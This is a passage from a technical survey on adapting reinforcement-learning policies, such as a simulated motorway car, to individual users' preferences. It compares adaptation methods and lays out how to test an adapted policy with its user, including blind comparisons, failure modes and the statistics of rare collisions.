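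A policy trained only for equal weights on all seven rewards learned faster and earned more reward than the adjustable one. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance (2025)* reports a more favourable result for an adjustable policy, on a humanoid robot that must follow commands but yield when pushed. The adjustable policy trained stably and was more robust than a fixed-weight policy with the same amount of training. The two policies' reward curves are not directly comparable because they use different weights.

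Changing the reward weights also disrupts common training techniques. Many walking robots train on harder ground once they cover enough distance. Namura and colleagues point out that a policy told to protect its load walks more cautiously, so it covers less distance and is moved to easier ground even though it is doing what it was told. A user could also set the weight for something essential to zero. *PCHC (2026)*, which trains an adjustable humanoid policy, keeps the essential task rewards outside the user's weighting. On the motorway, the collision penalty should be kept outside it too.

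An adjustable policy can only trade off rewards that its designers included. If lane position is one of them, a few dozen comparisons may be enough to find a new user's weights, but no setting will help a user who cares about road noise if no reward measures it. Fixed weights also can't express a wish to split the drive evenly between two lanes, as an earlier example showed.

### Serving many users

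Suppose a car maker wants to adapt the motorway car to 1,000 people. A drive lasts 50 seconds, and each user watches every drive they judge. The table uses the label counts from the published experiments. For the adjustable policy, it assumes 30 comparisons, which were enough in Barreto and colleagues' tests on text.

| Route | Drives to judge | Watching per user | New drives per user | Watching for 1,000 users |
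|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fusion | 2,000 | 28 hours | None | 28,000 hours |
| Fine-tuning on old runs, as in PREFINE | 120 | 1.7 hours | None | 1,700 hours |
| Fine-tuning on new runs, as in PrefPI | 150 | 2.1 hours | 150 | 2,100 hours |
| Adjustable policy | 60 | 0.8 hours | None | 800 hours |

Policy fusion needs the least new training, but it requires people to do by far the most watching unless a program can do the scoring. If every user prefers a particular lane, a single counting program can do the scoring for all of them.

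Computing time favours the adjustable policy once there are enough users. PREFINE took about 1.5 hours to fine-tune one policy, and the adjustable character controller took 120 hours to train, so the total times would be equal at 80 users. The tasks and hardware were different, so the real number could be several times higher or lower. If a tenth of the 1,000 users want something that the adjustable policy does not cover, fine-tuning for those 100 would take 150 hours, more than the original training.

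Separate policies also take up storage. PrefPI changes 467 million of the large robot policy's weights, which take up 0.93 gigabytes per user at two bytes each, while an adjustable policy stores a handful of numbers per user. PrefPI also runs both of its modes at every denoising step, so the adapted robot always needs more computation than the original.

### Which conditions favour which choice

The most useful check is how often the task policy already does what the user wants. The car spends 11 of 50 steps in the third lane without any adaptation, so fusion or planning is a sensible first attempt. If the behaviour appears only once in 1,000 runs, selecting among samples is impractical. Fine-tuning over several rounds then has a better chance, if the runs vary in the right direction. A few hundred stored runs are enough to tell these cases apart.

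Even familiar behaviour can require retraining if the goals conflict far in the future. Fusion suits preferences that the car can satisfy move by move. A planner can handle a conflict within its horizon, such as a slow lorry a few seconds ahead. But if the choice of road now matters only ten minutes later, a short plan will not account for it unless the task policy's probabilities happen to reflect it. Training on the combined reward is then safer, because the policy can learn to base the first decision on its later consequences.

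These recommendations can reverse depending on how easy and safe it is to collect new experience. In a fast simulator with both rewards available, training from scratch is often simpler than adaptation, and someone can try a dozen sets of reward weights overnight. On a public road, a learner that has to crash to correct its estimates is unacceptable, so the only option for retraining is to fine-tune on old runs. This suits a user who can label about 100 good drives, if the log contains that many. For a user with time for only 30 comparisons, an adjustable policy is the best option, but someone must have trained it in advance.

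## Testing an adapted policy with its user

Whichever method adapted the policy, the user still has to find out whether the car now drives the way they want and whether it is as safe as before.

### A test procedure

A useful test compares the adapted policy with the two policies it combines. The original task policy shows how often the car already does what the user wants and how often it crashes. The intent policy shows how the car drives when it follows only the inferred wish. If the user dislikes its choice of lanes, the inferred wish is probably wrong and changing the balance between the two policies won't help. If they like its choice of lanes but the adapted car seldom makes it, the balance is more likely the problem. The intent policy crashed in 30% to 73% of its motorway runs, so this comparison belongs in a simulator. Planning methods have no intent policy, but planning on the residual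 reward alone can take its place.

1. Define task success, compliance with the wish and harm in writing before the first run.
2. Choose a set of starting situations, including some in which the wish conflicts with the task.
3. Run all three policies from every start, in random order and in one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is driving.
4. Record success, compliance and harm in separate columns.
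5. Repeat this at several balance settings, pick one, and run it again from new starts.
6. Let the user choose between new drives without knowing which policy made them.
7. Repeat step 6 after some weeks of use.

The first three steps largely follow *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), which also describes what goes wrong without them. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one a success. In another case, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone reorganised the lab, it succeeded in none of 8 runs from the same starting positions. If a second policy had been tested only after the move, the change in the lab would have made it look bad.

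Using the same starts for both policies also makes it easier to detect a difference between them. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their own runs, compares two policies on the starts where their outcomes differ. Suppose the task policy and the adapted policy each drive from the same 200 starts, and in 20 of them exactly one of the two crashes. If the adapted policy crashes in 15 of those 20, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would happen by chance half the time.

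### Reading the columns

A single combined score would let better lane use offset extra crashes. Even separate columns can mislead, because a motorway run ends at the first collision. The intent policy for the user who avoids the first lane spent no time there, but it crashed in 73% of its runs, which reduced the time it could have spent in that lane. Lane use should therefore be measured as a share of the steps driven. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose inner workings are hidden, counts a run as failed if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. A similar column for runs that succeed, comply and stay safe is worth adding, because separate rates don't show how often these outcomes occur together. For example, if 60% of runs succeed and 60% comply, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

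The balance sweep shows what the user has to give up. For the user who prefers the third lane, Palattuparambil and colleagues tested three values of η, the threshold that controls how soon the wish weakens. At η = 1, the car spent 24.9 steps in the lane, had 0.10 collisions per run and scored 38.84 on the task. These results are all worse than at η = 0, though some of the gap may be noise. That leaves a choice between η = 0 and η = 2. Compared with η = 0, η = 2 adds 4.8 steps in the lane and lowers the score by 0.75. The user can choose by watching a few drives at each setting. The best result in a sweep is usually partly luck, so the chosen setting needs to be tested again with the fresh starts in step 5.

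### What failures look like

An agent that circles a preferred place gets excellent compliance figures. Repeated entries with no progress on the task in between are a sign of this behavior, but averages hide them. The grid agent's average of 1.46 visits per run would be the same if 73% of runs had two visits and the rest had none, in which case no run would satisfy a user who wanted exactly one. Counting the runs with no visits, one visit and several visits separates these cases.

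Hesitation occurs when the two policies favour different actions and the one that prevails keeps changing. The car drifts towards the third lane, turns back and tries again. It may still finish the run, so the success rate doesn't reveal the problem. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found similar behaviour in one of two successful runs of a robot that pushes a bowl. The robot moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds, compared with 4 in the other run. Counting lane changes that the car reverses within a few steps would detect the hesitation.

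In a third kind of failure, the car obeys the wish only where doing so loses no task value. Suppose the third lane is as fast as the others in 80 of 100 starts, and the adapted car uses it in all 80 and in none of the other 20. Its compliance is 80%, but it has never given up anything for the user. To detect this, the tester can use the task policy's Q-values to group the starts by how much task value the car would lose by moving over, then report compliance for each group. Some users want this behaviour, so the starts where moving over loses task value are good ones to show them.

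### How many runs rule out a rare harm

Suppose the adapted car completes 200 independent runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 1.5%. At 50 seconds per run, an hour of driving contains 72 runs, so a policy that had no collisions in the test could still have about one an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 runs without a collision, or 42 hours of driving.

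Any failure raises the number of runs needed. GS and colleagues calculated how many it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5%:

| Failures observed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 3 | 132 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

One suggestion is to start with a few runs and add more only while a pass still looks possible. This saves time, but the repeated checks weaken the guarantee. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of completing 45 runs without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by continuing to 77 runs, and passes the policy if it doesn't fail again, its chance of passing rises to 14.5%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a procedure designed for checking results as they come in. The procedure also uses graded outcomes instead of only success and failure, which reduces the number of runs.

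The published motorway results include too few runs to settle whether fusion is safe. With η = 0, the car that prefers the third lane crashed in 10 of 200 runs and the task policy in 14. The 95% intervals for these crash rates are about 2% to 9% and 4% to 11%, respectively. Without shared starts, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would require about 1,350 runs of each policy. The 200 runs also include 20 from each of ten random seeds. If each seed is a separately trained network, its 20 runs share that network's weaknesses and provide less information than independent runs would.

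The medical paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that there was none. For example, a program that counts only collisions does not record hard braking or near misses. A measured failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. In a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues measured a failure rate of 2.9% over 10,000 runs, which rose to 38.9% when they added moderate random errors to the policy's sensor readings.

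### Why the training score cannot replace the user

In the experiments on dynamic fusion, the program that produced the training scores also measured compliance. Suppose it counts the car's time steps in the third lane, and the count rises from 11 to 25. This shows that the method can change the targeted behaviour, but not whether the user is satisfied. The count would be the same if the user loved the new driving, hated it, or had wanted a quiet ride all along.

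People's preferences do not always match such scores. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the segment with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on a program's choices with policies trained on people's. With people's choices, average performance over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but on one walking dataset it fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

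Letting a language model judge in the user's place is also risky. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a model judged which of two replies better suited a stated preference. Its verdict matched the majority of three people in about 76% of single replies and 73% of tutoring dialogues.

The remedy is to ask the user to judge new drives, because their old scores cover drives by earlier versions of the task policy. The user watches the task policy and the adapted policy drive from the same start, in random order and without labels or lane counts, and picks the drive they prefer. *RoboArena* (2025) ranks robot policies by similar blind pairwise comparisons across many scenes. Twenty pairs take 33 minutes to watch, and a user with no preference would pick the adapted policy 15 or more times only 2% of the time. Ten pairs are seldom enough. In *Interactive Groupwise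 Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one of two feedback tools led to better policies in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, it would still do so in seven or more sessions 17% of the time. The user should also say whether each drive is acceptable, since they may prefer one drive but find both unacceptable.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

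Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this question with 308 people recruited online and analysed data from 280 of them. The participants watched an agent move around a small grid, where it could collect coloured balls, step in lava and reach a goal. The instructions fixed the value of everything, for example 4 points for a blue ball and −3 for lava.

In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's wrong moves. A program then looked among six policies trained in advance and proposed the one, out of those similar to the current policy, that agreed most with the corrections so far. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update:

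| Group | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice of the update, which took effect automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 boards, picked at random |
| Contrast | 73 | Both policies on a board where their scores differed most |

The main measure was how often a participant ended up with the policy that scored higher on average over the 18 boards. A second measure used only the corrected board. After the last round, participants also rated the agent and chose whether to play a game for a cash bonus themselves or have the agent play it.

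Feedback often failed to help. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% did so across all boards. The contrast group made the right choice across boards more often than any other group, and its lead was largest when an update made the policy worse. In those cases, the contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the same-board group 42.0%. People who saw only the familiar board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the instructions had warned them that updates could do harm. The same-board group was better at recognising improvements on that board, with 89.8% against 77.7%.

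The contrast group's final policies scored 9.77 on average, against 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Its members also let the agent play most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations was similar across groups, and members of the same-board group felt most strongly that they could see the effect of their feedback. Asking users whether they feel well informed is therefore a poor way to check how well informed they are.

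The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people can recognise a policy that suits their own taste. A choice counted as correct if the person picked the policy that scored higher under rewards the researchers had set. The researchers also used those rewards to find the contrast boards, which is impossible when a user's preferences are unknown. A workable alternative is to show the user drives in which the two policies most often choose different moves. These drives help find faults, but estimating how often the user prefers the adapted car still requires a random set of drives.

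The statistics for the main comparison probably also overstate the strength of the evidence. The reported test statistic for the contrast and same-board groups is 24,771, but with one value per person it could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526. The analysis must have counted each person's choices as separate observations, even though choices by the same person tend to be similar.

Other studies with real users leave similar gaps. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) learned rewards from people's ratings of two robotic tasks and found substantial variability between participants, so a method that does well on average may still fail a particular user. In *CRED*, 25 people chose between robot trajectories, and the researchers suggested that a few outlying results came from participants who had not followed the instructions. In a test of satisfaction,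 those participants might simply have different wishes. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), users rated the rules that a language model had derived from their requests, but they did not see the robot act on them during the study. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), six first-time users steered a robot live after a five-minute introduction and got about as far with the task as experienced users. That measures their steering skill, but a user might still dislike the result.

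### Preferences that change

A user who chooses the adapted car today may not choose it next month. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot in repeated sessions. One participant at first refused to let the robot deal with other people because they saw this as a matter of independence, but later used it selectively in noisy places. Another wanted the robot to take the lead throughout. Early behaviour did not always predict later preferences, so a user may come to like an adapted policy more or less than a single test session suggests.

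Events outside the car can also change a user's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) calibrates its simulated users on a study that measured 52 everyday preferences in the same people before and after life events. The simulated users change their preferences after 15% of such events, and two to five related preferences change together. For example, a new job might change both how fast someone wants to drive and which route they like.

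Using a system can change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose one over a human next time. The researchers asked about this choice immediately afterwards and warn that the effect might not last, which is a reason to wait some weeks before testing the car again.

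A user's answers can change even when their preferences haven't. Kharyal and colleagues note that raters adjust their standards over time, so a drive that earned 8 out of 10 in the first week might earn 6 after a month of better driving. Choices between two drives are less sensitive to this, because a higher standard lowers the ratings of both. Changing the interface can also change the answers, so both sessions should use the same one. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), people's choices between the same robot trajectories agreed only about 70% of the time when the interface changed.

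Repeating some old pairs helps to separate these causes. A few repeats within the first session show how often the user contradicts themselves even over a short time. If their answers to the old pairs change much more than that a month later, the wish has probably changed and needs to be inferred again. If those answers stay the same but the user now rejects the adapted car's new drives, the more likely cause is traffic or roads that the first test did not cover.
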